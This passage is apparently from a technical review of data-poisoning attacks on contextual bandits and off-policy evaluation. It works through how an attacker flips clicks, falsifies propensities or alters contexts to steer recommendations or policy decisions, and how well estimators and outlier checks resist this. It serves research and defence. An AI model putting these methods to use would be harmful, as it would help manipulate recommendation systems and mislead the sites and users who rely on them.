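In a small invented log, young readers have the vector $(1,0,1)$ and older readers have $(0,1,1)$. The last feature is 1 for everyone, so its weight reflects the article's general popularity. One young reader and ten older ones have seen the article, and $\lambda=1$. The table shows how the regression changes when one record's click value is changed from 0 to 1.

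| Changed record | Effect on the prediction for young readers | Effect on the prediction for older readers |
|---|---|---|
| The young reader's | +0.604 | +0.019 |
| One older reader's | +0.019 | +0.094 |

An attacker targeting young readers should change a young reader's record. This shifts the prediction for young readers 32 times as much as changing an older reader's record would, and it barely alters the prediction for older readers.

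### Choosing which rewards to change

The attacker picks a target context $x^*$ and a target article $a^*$, and adds changes $\Delta_a$ to the stored rewards $y_a$. Let $U_a$ be the upper bound of article $a$ for the reader $x^*$, meaning the prediction plus the bonus, when the site computes it from the altered rewards. The attacker looks for the changes that solve

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_a\|\Delta_a\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_{a^*}-U_a\ge\epsilon\ \text{ for every other article } a$$

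The margin $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that ensures the target scores strictly higher than every alternative. Changing rewards does not affect the bonuses, as in the case without contexts, because here the bonuses depend only on the logged contexts. The predictions are linear in the changes, so the problem is again a quadratic program with linear constraints.

For a fixed reader $x^*$, the prediction is a weighted sum of the stored rewards, in which record $i$ has the weight

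$$w_i=x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}x_i$$

Without contexts each of an arm's $n$ records has weight $1/n$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for that case carries over. If the attacker has to overcome one rival whose upper bound is higher by $g$, the smallest change has the norm

$$\|\Delta\|_2=\frac{g+\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in a^*}w_i^2+\sum_{i\in a}w_i^2}}$$

The attacker raises each of the target article's rewards in proportion to $w_i$ and lowers each of the rival article's rewards in the same proportion. When the log covers all directions evenly, $V_a$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so $w_i$ is roughly proportional to the inner product $x_i^\top x^*$. The attacker therefore makes the largest changes to the records of readers who closely resemble the target reader.

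Some weights are negative, and for these the attacker does the reverse. If a reader's features are opposite to those of $x^*$, the attacker lowers that reader's reward for the target article and raises it for the rival. This works because a linear model fitted to data in which an article is unpopular with one kind of reader predicts that it will be popular with the opposite kind.

A record from a reader identical to $x^*$ has the weight $x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}x^*$, which is the square of the factor $\|x^*\|_{V_a^{-1}}$ in the bonus. The weight is 0.604 and the factor 0.777 for the young reader above, compared with 0.094 and 0.307 for an older reader. When the bonus is large, one false record from a similar reader could therefore change the prediction greatly.

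### When no change to the rewards is enough

Ma and colleagues prove exactly when the program has no solution. The attacker can't make $a^*$ win for $x^*$ by the margin $\epsilon$ if and only if some rival $a$ meets both of these conditions:

1. $X_{a^*}x^*=0$ and $X_ax^*=0$
2. $\alpha_{a^*}\|x^*\|_{V_{a^*}^{-1}}<\epsilon+\alpha_a\|x^*\|_{V_a^{-1}}$

The first condition means that every reader who saw either article has an inner product of zero with $x^*$. All the weights $w_i$ are then zero, so both predictions for $x^*$ stay at zero whatever rewards the attacker writes. The choice between the two articles then depends only on the bonuses, and under the second condition the target's bonus is too small to win by the margin. If any record of either article has a nonzero weight, the attacker can raise the target's prediction or lower the rival's as far as necessary.

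Once the first condition holds, both norms equal $\|x^*\|/\sqrt\lambda$, so the second condition reduces to $(\alpha_{a^*}-\alpha_a)\|x^*\|/\sqrt\lambda<\epsilon$. Under LinUCB the two values of $\alpha$ are equal, so the condition always holds. Under OFUL the target can still win on its bonus alone if the site has collected enough data on it from other kinds of reader.

More data can therefore let the attacker steer more readers. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with four articles, three features and one record per article. The target's only record has the context $(2,0,0)$ and article 1's has $(1,0,0)$, so neither gives information about readers whose first feature is zero. With $\epsilon=1$ and the constants they chose, article 1 protects a disc of these readers with a radius of about 5.8. Adding a record of article 1 with the context $(0,0,0.5)$ reduces the disc to a line segment. The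 segment extends about 7.8 in each direction, further than the disc did, because the new record also raises article 1's bonus. After adding a record of the target with the context $(0,1,0)$ as well, article 1 protects only the origin.

In an ordinary log the contexts usually span the whole space, so the attacker can steer any reader, but more data make a larger change necessary. Suppose $\lambda=1$, the target article's $n$ records all have the context $x^*$ with length 1, and the attacker changes only those records. Closing a gap of size 1 is impossible with no records, and otherwise takes a change with norm $(n+1)/\sqrt n$, which is 2 for one record and about 10 for a hundred.

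The theorem assumes a reward can be any number. In a click log, each reward is 0 or 1, so the target's prediction can't exceed the sum of its positive weights. The attacker may therefore fail even where the theorem guarantees a solution.

The theorem also depends on each article having its own weight vector, so that a changed reward affects only the article in that record. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, study live algorithms in which all arms share one weight vector and differ in their features. In their example, the target arm has features $(0,1)$ and a true mean reward of 1, and its two rivals have features $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$. The rivals' features add up to four times the target's, so if the target's estimated reward is 1, theirs add up to 4 and at least one must be 2 or more. To prevent this, the attacker would have to keep falsifying the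 target's own rewards throughout the run. With only one rival, the attacker can succeed with little tampering by lowering that rival's rewards.

### The experiment on artificial logs

Ma and colleagues first tested the attack on simulated data. Each of the 100 trials had five arms, ten features and 1,000 records, with contexts drawn evenly from all directions and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target was always the arm with the lowest upper bound for the chosen context, and the margin was 0.001. All 100 attacks succeeded, as expected from the theorem when the log covers every direction.

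One trial shows how the program divides the work between the arms.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 (target) | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound before | 0.204 | 0.097 | 0.959 | 0.507 | 0.818 |
| Upper bound after | 0.204 | 0.605 | 0.604 | 0.507 | 0.604 |

The attacker raises the target's estimated reward and lowers those of the two strongest rivals to a common level, so that the target leads both by the margin. Arms 1 and 4 were already below that level, so the attacker doesn't change their records.

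The median effort ratio, the norm of the changes divided by the norm of the rewards, was 0.26 over the 100 trials. This ratio doesn't give the number of records changed, although Ma and colleagues conclude from it that "the attacker needs to only manipulate about 26% of the rewards". In the trial above, the attacker altered the records of three arms out of five, or roughly 600 of the 1,000 if the arms had similar numbers of records. A typical reward in this simulation has a size of about 0.33, so the norm of all the rewards is about 10.5 and the norm of a median attack is about 2.7. Spread over 600 records, that is about 0.11 per record, so the attacker makes small changes to most of the log.

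### The experiment on Yahoo's log

Ma and colleagues then simulated the attack on clicks from the Today Module, the main news panel on Yahoo's front page. The full dataset has 45,811,883 visits over ten days in May 2009, according to *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018). Yahoo had chosen the articles for these visits at random. It reduced more than 1,000 raw features of each reader to six numbers, according to Li and colleagues' 2010 paper. Five measure how closely the reader belongs to each of five groups of similar readers, and they add up to 1. The sixth is always 1.

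The pool of articles kept changing, so Ma and colleagues used a period of just over three hours on 1 May when the same 20 articles were available. They trained the algorithm on 8,000 visits and tested it on 163,667, but they give a total of 243,667 for the period, which leaves 72,000 visits unexplained. A training set of 80,000 would account for the difference, but 8,000 is probably right. The published effort ratios imply about 251 clicks in the training log, which is 3.1% of 8,000 and close to the 3.4% click rate that *Double Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) reports for random choice on the same dataset.

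A click is either 0 or 1, and finding the smallest set of records to flip is a combinatorial problem. Ma and colleagues approximate it in two steps:

1. Solve the quadratic program with each altered reward allowed to take any value between 0 and 1.
2. Round every altered reward to 0 or 1 by comparing it with a threshold. Try 10,000 thresholds and keep the one that makes the target article win with the fewest flips.

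The researchers attacked the most common reader vector in the test data, another that appeared 106 times, and a third that appeared only once. Several people can share a vector, so each one represents a type of reader. For each type, the target was again the article with the lowest upper bound.

| Target reader | Visits in test data | Flipped rewards | Share of training log | Effort ratio | Test visits with a different article |
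|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 1.0% | 0.572 | 53.9% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.189 | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 | 0.2% | 0.275 | 50.4% |

All three attacks succeeded, and every flip turned a non-click on the target article into a click. Erasing clicks on the 19 rival articles would have achieved little, since each had only about a dozen. Instead of using the optimizer, the attacker could have ranked the target article's non-clicks by their weight $w_i$ and turned them into clicks from the top until the article won. The thresholds may also have caused a few unnecessary flips, because records with identical contexts have identical weights, so the rounding flips all of them or none.

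Measuring the changed clicks as a share of the whole log understates their effect on a single article. With 20 articles chosen at random, each has about 400 of the 8,000 records and about 12 clicks. Adding 82 clicks changes a fifth of an article's records and raises its click rate from about 3% to about 24%. Adding 19 raises the rate to about 8%, and adding nine raises it to about 5%.

The number of flips depends on the gap between the upper bounds and on the total weight of the records of similar readers, not simply on how common the reader is. Steering the middle reader took fewer flips than steering the rarest one, but the attacker was also promoting a different article, number 3 instead of number 8. The published results don't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the weight.

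### What happens to other readers

The last column of the table gives the *side effect*, the share of test visits on which the altered log led the algorithm to choose a different article. This share is far larger than necessary. Steering a type of reader who appears once in 163,667 visits changed the algorithm's choice on about 82,000 of those visits.

Yahoo's features help explain this, because they are all positive or zero and include a constant 1 for every reader. The inner product of any two readers' vectors therefore lies between 1 and 2, and the angle between them is at most 60 degrees. As a result, a false click from one reader tends to raise the prediction for others too, mainly through the weight on the constant feature. The attacks with 82 and 19 flips both promoted article 8 and overlapped in the records they changed, which fits their similar side effects. Only nine false clicks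 promoted article 3, which probably didn't raise its predictions enough for it to be chosen for most other readers.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a site could detect an attack by its side effects. They could measure these exactly because they had the genuine log, but the site has only the altered one. It can compare tonight's policy with yesterday's, but a sudden change of articles may be legitimate on a news site. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* confirms that readers' interests shifted during the ten days of the Yahoo data.

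Comparing click rates is more practical. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, suggest monitoring the difference between each arm's average reward in old and new data. This would easily expose the attack with 82 flips, since no ordinary article's click rate jumps from 3% to 24%. The large side effect makes detection even easier, because once the new policy shows article 8 to half of all visitors, a few hundred live visits are enough to reveal that its real click rate is far below the one in the log. However, this second check works only after those visitors have seen the attacker's article.

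The attack on the middle reader would be much harder to notice. Over 400 showings, chance alone moves a 3% click rate by about 0.9 percentage points either way. Nine extra clicks move it by 2.3 points, which would be unusual for an article with a known click rate, but much less so among 20 articles of differing popularity.

### Why side effects can shrink

In further simulations with five arms and 2,000 records, Ma and colleagues increased the number of features and measured the side effect on 1,000 random contexts. The median side effect fell from 0.435 to 0.090 and then to 0.035. Changing the number of arms while keeping two features had no clear effect, with medians of 0.249, 0.317 and 0.224.

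The fall has a geometric explanation. When the log covers all directions evenly, the attack shifts an article's weight vector almost exactly along $x^*$, so the prediction for another reader with feature vector $x$ changes in proportion to $x^\top x^*$. For two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, this inner product has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.32 for ten and 0.1 for a hundred. In high dimensions, most readers' feature vectors are nearly at right angles to the target's, so their predictions hardly change.

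Ma and colleagues infer that attacks on real systems with many features will be hard to detect from side effects. That follows only if real readers' feature vectors are as spread out as the simulated ones. The Yahoo log has six features, yet two of the three attacks on it had larger side effects than the median in any of these simulations. Readers of a site with a thousand features may still have similar vectors, especially if the vectors include a constant feature to capture an article's general popularity.

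An attacker could also try to limit the side effects, which Ma and colleagues leave as an open question. They note that the program can handle several target readers at once, with one set of constraints for each. The attacker could protect other readers' choices in the same way, by adding constraints for each of them that keep the original article ranked first. These constraints are also linear, so the program remains easy to solve if it has a solution.

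Such an attack may be impossible. Suppose the target reader's features lie exactly halfway between those of two other readers, and the attacker wants both of them to keep seeing the same article as before. For every article, the prediction for the reader in the middle is the average of the predictions for the other two. If the target article has a lower prediction than the original for both of them, it also has a lower prediction for the reader in the middle, and only differences in the bonus could make up the gap. Such attacks would also tend to require larger changes to the log, because every added constraint rules out some of the smaller ones.

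### Changing the reader instead of the log

An attacker with no access to the log may be able to alter the data the site receives about one reader. Garcelon and colleagues consider malware on a reader's computer that changes cookies or browsing history, so the site receives a false context but records the reader's real response. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the context that makes the site choose the target article.

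This attack can succeed against LinUCB only if the algorithm would already choose the target article for some context, real or invented. An attacker who edits rewards doesn't face this limit and can promote an article that the algorithm would otherwise show to nobody. In simulations with 100 contexts, Garcelon and colleagues' attack on LinUCB succeeded 88% of the time on artificial data and more than 99.9% of the time on two real datasets of ratings. A faster approximation succeeded 98% of the time on one of the real datasets but only 4% on the other.

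The site still stores the false context next to the genuine reward, so this attack also contaminates the log. *Learning to Attack* (2026) develops a version for attackers who don't know how the algorithm works internally. The attacker learns during the run which visits are worth attacking, and keeps the altered contexts within limits meant to evade detection. With a budget of 200 in a run of 5,000 rounds, the attack was 2.8 times as effective as earlier ones. It was designed to make the algorithm perform badly in general, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker can steer one kind of reader without changing the articles other readers see.

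## Corrupting the estimate that decides whether a policy is adopted

Before a site adopts a new policy, it usually wants to know how well the policy will perform. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from an old log, for example by replay or with the inverse propensity estimate. One reason to use a log, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), is that repeated A/B tests, which show the new policy to some visitors and the old one to the rest, carry risks and raise ethical problems. The site may then use the estimate to approve or reject the policy or to choose among several candidates, or it may train a policy to maximize the estimate.

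An attacker can get a bad policy adopted, or a good one rejected, just by changing this estimate. The decision can also go wrong without an attacker. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a system with delayed rewards in which the ordinary weaknesses of these estimates combine to reverse the choice of policy.

### How far one record moves the estimate

Write $w_i=\pi(a_i\mid x_i)/p_i$ for the weight of record $i$ in the inverse propensity estimate. If an attacker changes the reward in that record by $\Delta r_i$, the estimate over $n$ records moves by

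$$\Delta\hat V=\frac{w_i}{n}\,\Delta r_i$$

When a new policy always takes the recorded action, $w_i=1/p_i$. In a log of 10,000 records, turning one non-click into a click then moves the estimate by 0.0002 if that record's propensity is 0.5, and by 0.01 if it is 0.01. On a site with a 4% click rate, the larger shift is a quarter of that rate. An attacker would need to change 50 records with a propensity of 0.5 to match it.

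This is the same weakness that the earlier attacks exploited in an arm with little logged data, but here the site doesn't have to be learning anything.

An invented log shows what this means for a decision. For 8,000 of its 10,000 visitors, the new policy would show an article that the old policy showed half the time. For the other 2,000, it would show one that the old policy showed 1% of the time. The log then has about 4,000 matching records with a weight of 2 and 20 with a weight of 100, and all other records have a weight of zero. Suppose that 160 of the 4,000 are clicks, and one of the 20. The estimate is

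$$\frac{160\times2+1\times100}{10{,}000}=0.042$$

The old policy has a click rate of 4%, and the site will adopt the new policy if its estimated click rate reaches 5%. One false click among the 20 rare records raises the estimate to 5.2%, which is enough for the site to adopt it. An attacker who wants to block the new policy could instead erase the one genuine click in those records, lowering the estimate to 3.2%. Nobody could detect the false click from the numbers alone, because at a true click rate of 4%, 20 showings produce two or more clicks by chance about one time in five.

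A cautious site might require the estimate minus two standard errors to reach 5%. False clicks on rare records raise the standard error along with the estimate, so the attacker needs seven instead of one, which is still less than 0.1% of the log.

The attacker has to know roughly what the new policy would do, because a record that doesn't match it has no weight. This knowledge matters less when the site uses the log to train or select a policy. Suppose a candidate policy shows a rare article with probability 0.1 to the readers who saw it in the log. A false click on a record with a propensity of 0.01 then has a weight of 10 and adds 0.001 to the estimate. If the policy always showed the article to those readers, the same click would add 0.01. Maximizing the estimate therefore favors policies that show those readers the article more often, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the final policy.

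### Falsified propensities

An attacker can do similar damage without changing any reward. If the new policy always takes the recorded action, changing a record's propensity from $p$ to $p'$ moves the estimate by

$$\Delta\hat V=\frac{r_i}{n}\left(\frac1{p'}-\frac1p\right)$$

In the invented log, the attacker can take one of the 160 genuine clicks and change its propensity from 0.5 to 0.01. Its weight rises from 2 to 100, which adds 0.0098 to the estimate, almost as much as a false click on a rare record. The number of clicks stays correct, so comparing the log with other records of the site's traffic would not reveal the change. The attacker also has more targets, because any of the 160 clicks will work, while only 20 records had a high weight to begin with.

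A propensity can also be arbitrarily close to zero. A reward of 500 in a column of clicks is obviously wrong, but a propensity of 0.0001 may be genuine on a site with thousands of articles. If one click is logged with that propensity, the estimate for the invented log rises to 1.04, which is impossible for a click rate.

Analysts can test for bad propensities by checking that the weights average about 1 over the log. In the invented log, four clicks with a falsified propensity of 0.01 nearly double the estimate, to 0.081, but raise the average weight only from 1 to 1.039. Chance alone moves this average by about 0.045 either way, so the test would miss the attack. A site that has kept a copy of the old policy can do better by recomputing every propensity and comparing it with the logged value.

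### Clipping, self-normalised weights and the doubly robust estimator

Analysts have several ways to tame large weights, all of which they developed to reduce random error. *Clipping* replaces every weight above a limit $M$ with $M$. The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of each arm in each context, and uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors:

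$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+w_i\bigl(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The table shows the results of applying each of them to the invented log. The doubly robust row uses a fixed model that predicts a click rate of 4% for every article and reader. The last two columns show the results after the attacker changes the propensity logged for one genuine click from 0.5 to 0.01 or 0.0001.

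| Estimator | Genuine log | One false click on a rare record | Propensity changed to 0.01 | Propensity changed to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 1.042 |
| Clipped at 20 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Self-normalised | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.521 |
| Doubly robust | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 1.002 |

Only clipping reduces the effect of a false click, from 0.01 to 0.002. With clipping and rewards between 0 and 1, each record adds between 0 and $M/n$ to the estimate, whatever its fields contain, so an attacker who alters $k$ records can't move the estimate by more than $kM/n$. This limit holds only if the site reads each record's propensity from the record itself. If it estimates the propensities from the whole log, one altered record can change the weights of others.

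Clipping biases the estimate downward for policies that differ from the old one. If every article in the invented log had a true click rate of 4%, the clipped estimate would average 3.4%, because the 20 rare records now represent only 400 visitors instead of 2,000. More data doesn't remove this bias. The bias also helps an attacker who wants to keep the old policy, since an equally good new one already looks worse.

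The bias also weakens the protection that clipping provides. With a fixed threshold of 5%, clipping raises the number of false clicks the attacker needs from one to eight. But a policy with a genuine click rate of 5% would score only about 4.2% after clipping, and if a site lowered its threshold to that level to admit such policies, four false clicks could mislead it.

Self-normalising does almost nothing against a false click. The weights already add up to about $n$ when the logged propensities are correct, so dividing by their sum instead of $n$ changes little. It does keep an estimated click rate between 0 and 1, even with absurd propensities, because the result is always a weighted average of recorded rewards. The bias it adds is small and disappears as the log grows.

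Self-normalising also lets an attacker lower the estimate by changing a single non-click record. A non-click contributes zero to the plain estimate whatever its weight, but in the self-normalised estimate its weight is included in the denominator. If the attacker changes the propensity recorded for one non-click from 0.5 to 0.0001, the self-normalised estimate halves to 0.021. To halve the plain estimate, the attacker would have to tamper with many records.

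*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* explains that the doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is correct. With a correct reward model, this holds only if errors in the propensities are unrelated to chance variation in the rewards. The differences $r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)$ then average to zero even when multiplied by wrong weights. An attacker can break this condition by looking at the rewards before choosing which propensities to falsify. For a click, the difference is 0.96, and by giving it a huge weight the attacker can move the estimate as far as they like, however good the model is.

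The estimator helps against an attacker who can tamper with only the data used to fit the model. If a false click makes the model predict too many clicks on an article, the genuine records of that article show fewer clicks than predicted, and the correction brings the estimate back down. But sites often fit the model to the same log they use for the correction, so the false click affects both the model and the correction.

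### An attack on five evaluation methods

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested how much an attacker could shift such estimates in multi-step problems. Their attacker has the data and the policy under evaluation, and knows how the analyst fits any models. They consider this realistic in healthcare, where researchers often publish models so that others can check them before use. The attacker can alter only a limited share of the records, each by a limited amount.

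Finding the best such alteration exactly is infeasible, because the attacker would have to try every possible subset of records and refit the analyst's models each time. Lobo and colleagues approximate it with *influence functions*, a tool from statistics for predicting how an estimate responds to a small change in one data point. Write $\rho$ for the estimate, $\psi_i$ for the part of record $i$ that the attacker can alter, and $\theta$ for the parameters that the analyst fits by minimizing a loss $L$ with second-derivative matrix $H$. The influence of the record is

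$$I_i\approx\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\psi_i}-\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\theta}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi_i}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the change, like $w_i/n$ for a flipped click. The second is the effect through the refitted model. The attack then has three steps:

1. Compute the influence of every record and select those with the largest.
2. Move each selected record as far as the limit allows in the direction that shifts the estimate most.
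3. Try different fractions of this move on the real estimator, and keep the largest one that shifts the estimate the right way.

Since this is an approximation, the best possible attack could do more damage than the experiments show.

In the experiments, the attacker altered only the recorded states, such as a patient's measurements, not the rewards. The analyst used logistic regression to estimate the propensities from these states, so altering the states also distorted those estimates. The attack therefore works even when the log doesn't record propensities.

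Lobo and colleagues attacked five estimators. Bellman residual minimization (BRM) fits a model of future rewards and uses no weights. Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) uses unnormalised weights, and it equals the inverse propensity estimate when there is only one step. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) and its consistent per-decision variant (CPDIS) normalise the weights, and both become the self-normalised estimator when there is only one step. The weighted doubly robust method (WDR) combines a model with normalised weights.

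The five tasks were simulations of cancer treatment, HIV treatment, a car climbing a hill, a pole balancing on a cart, and movement across a grid. For each task, the table gives a 95% interval over ten datasets for the error, as a percentage of the original estimate.

| Task | BRM | PDIS | WIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 9.0–10.7 | 0.7 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 1.4–2.4 | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
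| Grid | 95–98 | 97–98 | 0 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Pole on cart | 0 | 4.5–41 billion | 0–0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car on hill | 0.1 | 98–100 | 100 | 47–99 | 0 |

Lobo and colleagues give both 5% and 100% as the share of records they altered to get these figures. The lower number is probably right, because a separate test on the HIV task with 5% of the records altered produced an error of 334% for BRM, close to the range in the table. Each alteration was half the typical distance between two states in the data. That could move a patient's record halfway to that of an unrelated patient, although Lobo and colleagues call it small.

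None of these results comes from a bandit, and some could not occur in one. In a multi-step problem, the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. The experiments kept every estimated propensity at or above 0.01, which limits the weight of a single step to 100, but ten steps with that weight multiply to $10^{20}$. This is how the error in the cart-pole problem could reach several billion percent. In a one-step problem with 10,000 records and rewards of 0 or 1, a single record could contribute at most 0.01 to the estimate under the same limit.

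The errors of BRM and WDR in the HIV task also arise partly because the task has many steps, and an error in the predicted value of a later state carries over to earlier ones. That effect doesn't apply to bandits, but a doubly robust estimator can still be worse than either simple weighting or a model alone, since the attacker can exploit both the weighting and the model. In the HIV task, WDR's error was 140% or more, while PDIS's was below 3%.

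The two normalised estimators were affected least, with errors below 1% in four of the five tasks. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalising limits the importance of any one record, especially when rewards are spread evenly over time. A simpler reason may be that a weighted average of nearly identical numbers barely depends on the weights, so false weights do little harm if every recorded sequence earned about the same total. That protection would not carry over to a click log, where rewards are either 0 or 1. The experiments also don't show how normalised estimators respond to false rewards, because the attacker didn't change the rewards.

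Random alterations of the same size as the planned ones had almost no effect. In the cancer and HIV tasks, an attacker who picked records at random but moved each one in the most harmful direction did nearly as much damage as the full attack, so the direction of the changes mattered more there than the choice of records. Attacks on some estimators also grew stronger when the logging policy differed more from the policy under evaluation. In the HIV task, raising the share of random actions in the log from 5% to 25% increased the error of WDR from 118% to 1,489%.

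Lobo and colleagues then looked for the altered records with two standard outlier detectors, Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest. Local Outlier Factor flagged at most 8% of the altered records in the tests with WDR, about the same as its false alarm rate. Isolation Forest flagged every altered record in the cancer task, but also 26% of the genuine ones. Lobo and colleagues count this as a failure. An analyst could discard everything it flagged and evaluate the policy on the remaining 74% of the genuine data, though the estimate would then leave out unusual patients. This would not work in the grid task, because Isolation Forest flagged 90% of the genuine records there.

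### Estimators for noisy rewards

Recent estimators reduce the influence of extreme records more smoothly than clipping does. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the average of the weighted rewards with

$$\hat V_{\text{LSE}}=\frac1\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda w_i r_i}\right),\qquad\lambda<0$$

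When $\lambda$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary inverse propensity estimate. When $\lambda$ is more negative, $e^{\lambda w_i r_i}$ is close to zero for a record with a very large weighted reward, so that record adds almost nothing to the sum. A single record in a long log can shift the estimate by only about $1/(|\lambda|n)$, however large its weight. With $\lambda=-0.1$ and 10,000 records, that is 0.001, half the limit from clipping at 20.

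This estimator is also biased downward. It gives 0.030 instead of 0.042 on the invented log, and would score a policy with a true click rate of 5% at about 0.037. An attacker would need eight false clicks on rare records to raise the new policy to that level, compared with four with clipping and one with neither method.

Behnamnia and colleagues measured the same trade-off in a simulation where a few weighted rewards were very large. The log-sum-exponential estimator had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 133.5 for the self-normalised estimator. But it underestimated the true value by 0.615 on average, while the self-normalised estimator was almost unbiased.

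They name adversarial tampering as one source of noise in logged rewards, but their guarantee covers a weaker kind of corruption. It assumes that the reward distribution has shifted and that every reward is still drawn independently from the shifted distribution. The learned policy's regret then grows by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the true and shifted distributions. The shift can depend on the context and the arm, so the theorem could cover a fault that records every showing of article B as a click, but not an attacker who reads the finished log and picks the non-clicks with the largest weights.

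Behnamnia and colleagues also calculate the effect of adding $m$ outliers to $n$ genuine records. If the weighted rewards have finite variance, the extra error is of order $m\sqrt n/(n+m)$, which vanishes as the log grows only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. This too assumes that the outliers are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The bound on a single record's effect follows directly from the formula and holds against any attacker, but the paper doesn't extend it to a guarantee for the policy a site would learn.

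Their experiments on noisy rewards also use random errors. They turned images of handwritten characters into a bandit problem in which each arm is a possible label and the right label earns a reward of 1. They then changed rewards from 1 to 0 at random. With half of the rewards erased this way, the policy trained with their estimator still labelled 88.7% of images correctly, about the same as with genuine rewards. This is a mild test because erasing half of the rewards at random halves every arm's average and leaves the order of the arms unchanged, whereas an attacker would erase the rewards of only one arm.

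Errors in the propensities did more harm. The researchers multiplied the weights by random factors with a mean of 1 and a variance of 100. When the logging policy was fairly random, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 82.2% with the log-sum-exponential estimator, and from 86.9% to 21.7% with another method that shrinks large weights. Since random errors did so much damage to the second method, a site that uses it has reason to worry about errors chosen by an attacker, though the experiment doesn't show how many the attacker would need.

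*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) presents the logarithmic smoothing estimator, which replaces each weighted reward $w_ir_i$ with $\log(1+\lambda w_ir_i)/\lambda$ for a positive $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, a weighted reward of 100 counts as 24, and one of 10,000 as 69. An attacker who falsifies propensities therefore gains less and less from making them smaller, but unlike clipping, smoothing sets no fixed limit on the gain. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to logs that arrive in batches. In their comparison of estimators, Behnamnia and colleagues list logarithmic smoothing as having no guarantee for noisy rewards.

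Protection against rare, very large rewards differs from protection against an attacker, though the same estimators often help with both. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025), which studies live algorithms, proves a result for genuine rewards with a wide range and leaves adversarial corruption to future work. The word "corruption" can also mean two things. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), samples are corrupted at random, each with the same probability. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses a guarantee that holds when an adversary chooses which samples to corrupt, up to a fixed share of the data.

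Both of these papers on multi-step learning rely on a trimmed mean, which limits the effect of values far from the rest. This would be awkward to apply to importance-weighted clicks, because a genuine click can also be far from the rest. In the invented log, the genuine click on a rare record has a weighted reward of 100, while every other record has 0 or 2. That click looks exactly like a false one, and it is the only click from the 2,000 visitors for whom the new policy would choose the rare article.

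## Adding fake records before a system goes live

An attacker who can't access a site's systems can still pose as a customer and submit false film ratings. If the site later warm-starts a bandit algorithm from its ratings, the algorithm treats the false ones as genuine. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues calculate how many false ratings an attacker needs when all of them must be in the log before the algorithm launches.

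### The trade in reviews

Sellers already buy ratings in large numbers. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, monitored private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. The reviewer typically buys the product, posts a five-star review and is refunded through PayPal. Research assistants examined a random selection of posts and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, estimated that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases in a 2023 Amazon dataset shows strong signs of coordinated recruitment.

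These studies show that false records with valid values enter a real log, and many stay there for months. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found that Amazon eventually deleted about half the reviews of the products they tracked, after an average delay of more than 100 days. A system that learned from the reviews in the meantime would have learned from the false ones too. The studies are not evidence of attacks on bandit algorithms, because the sellers wanted more sales and the researchers didn't examine what any learning algorithm did with the reviews.

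The sellers bought positive reviews of their own products but no negative reviews of their rivals' products. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio attribute this to cost. A seller gets most of the price back as revenue when it buys a review of its own product, but it pays the full price when it buys one of a rival's product, and any sales the rival loses may go to other competitors. Most published attacks on bandits instead lower the rewards of every arm except the target.

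### Lowering rivals while the system runs

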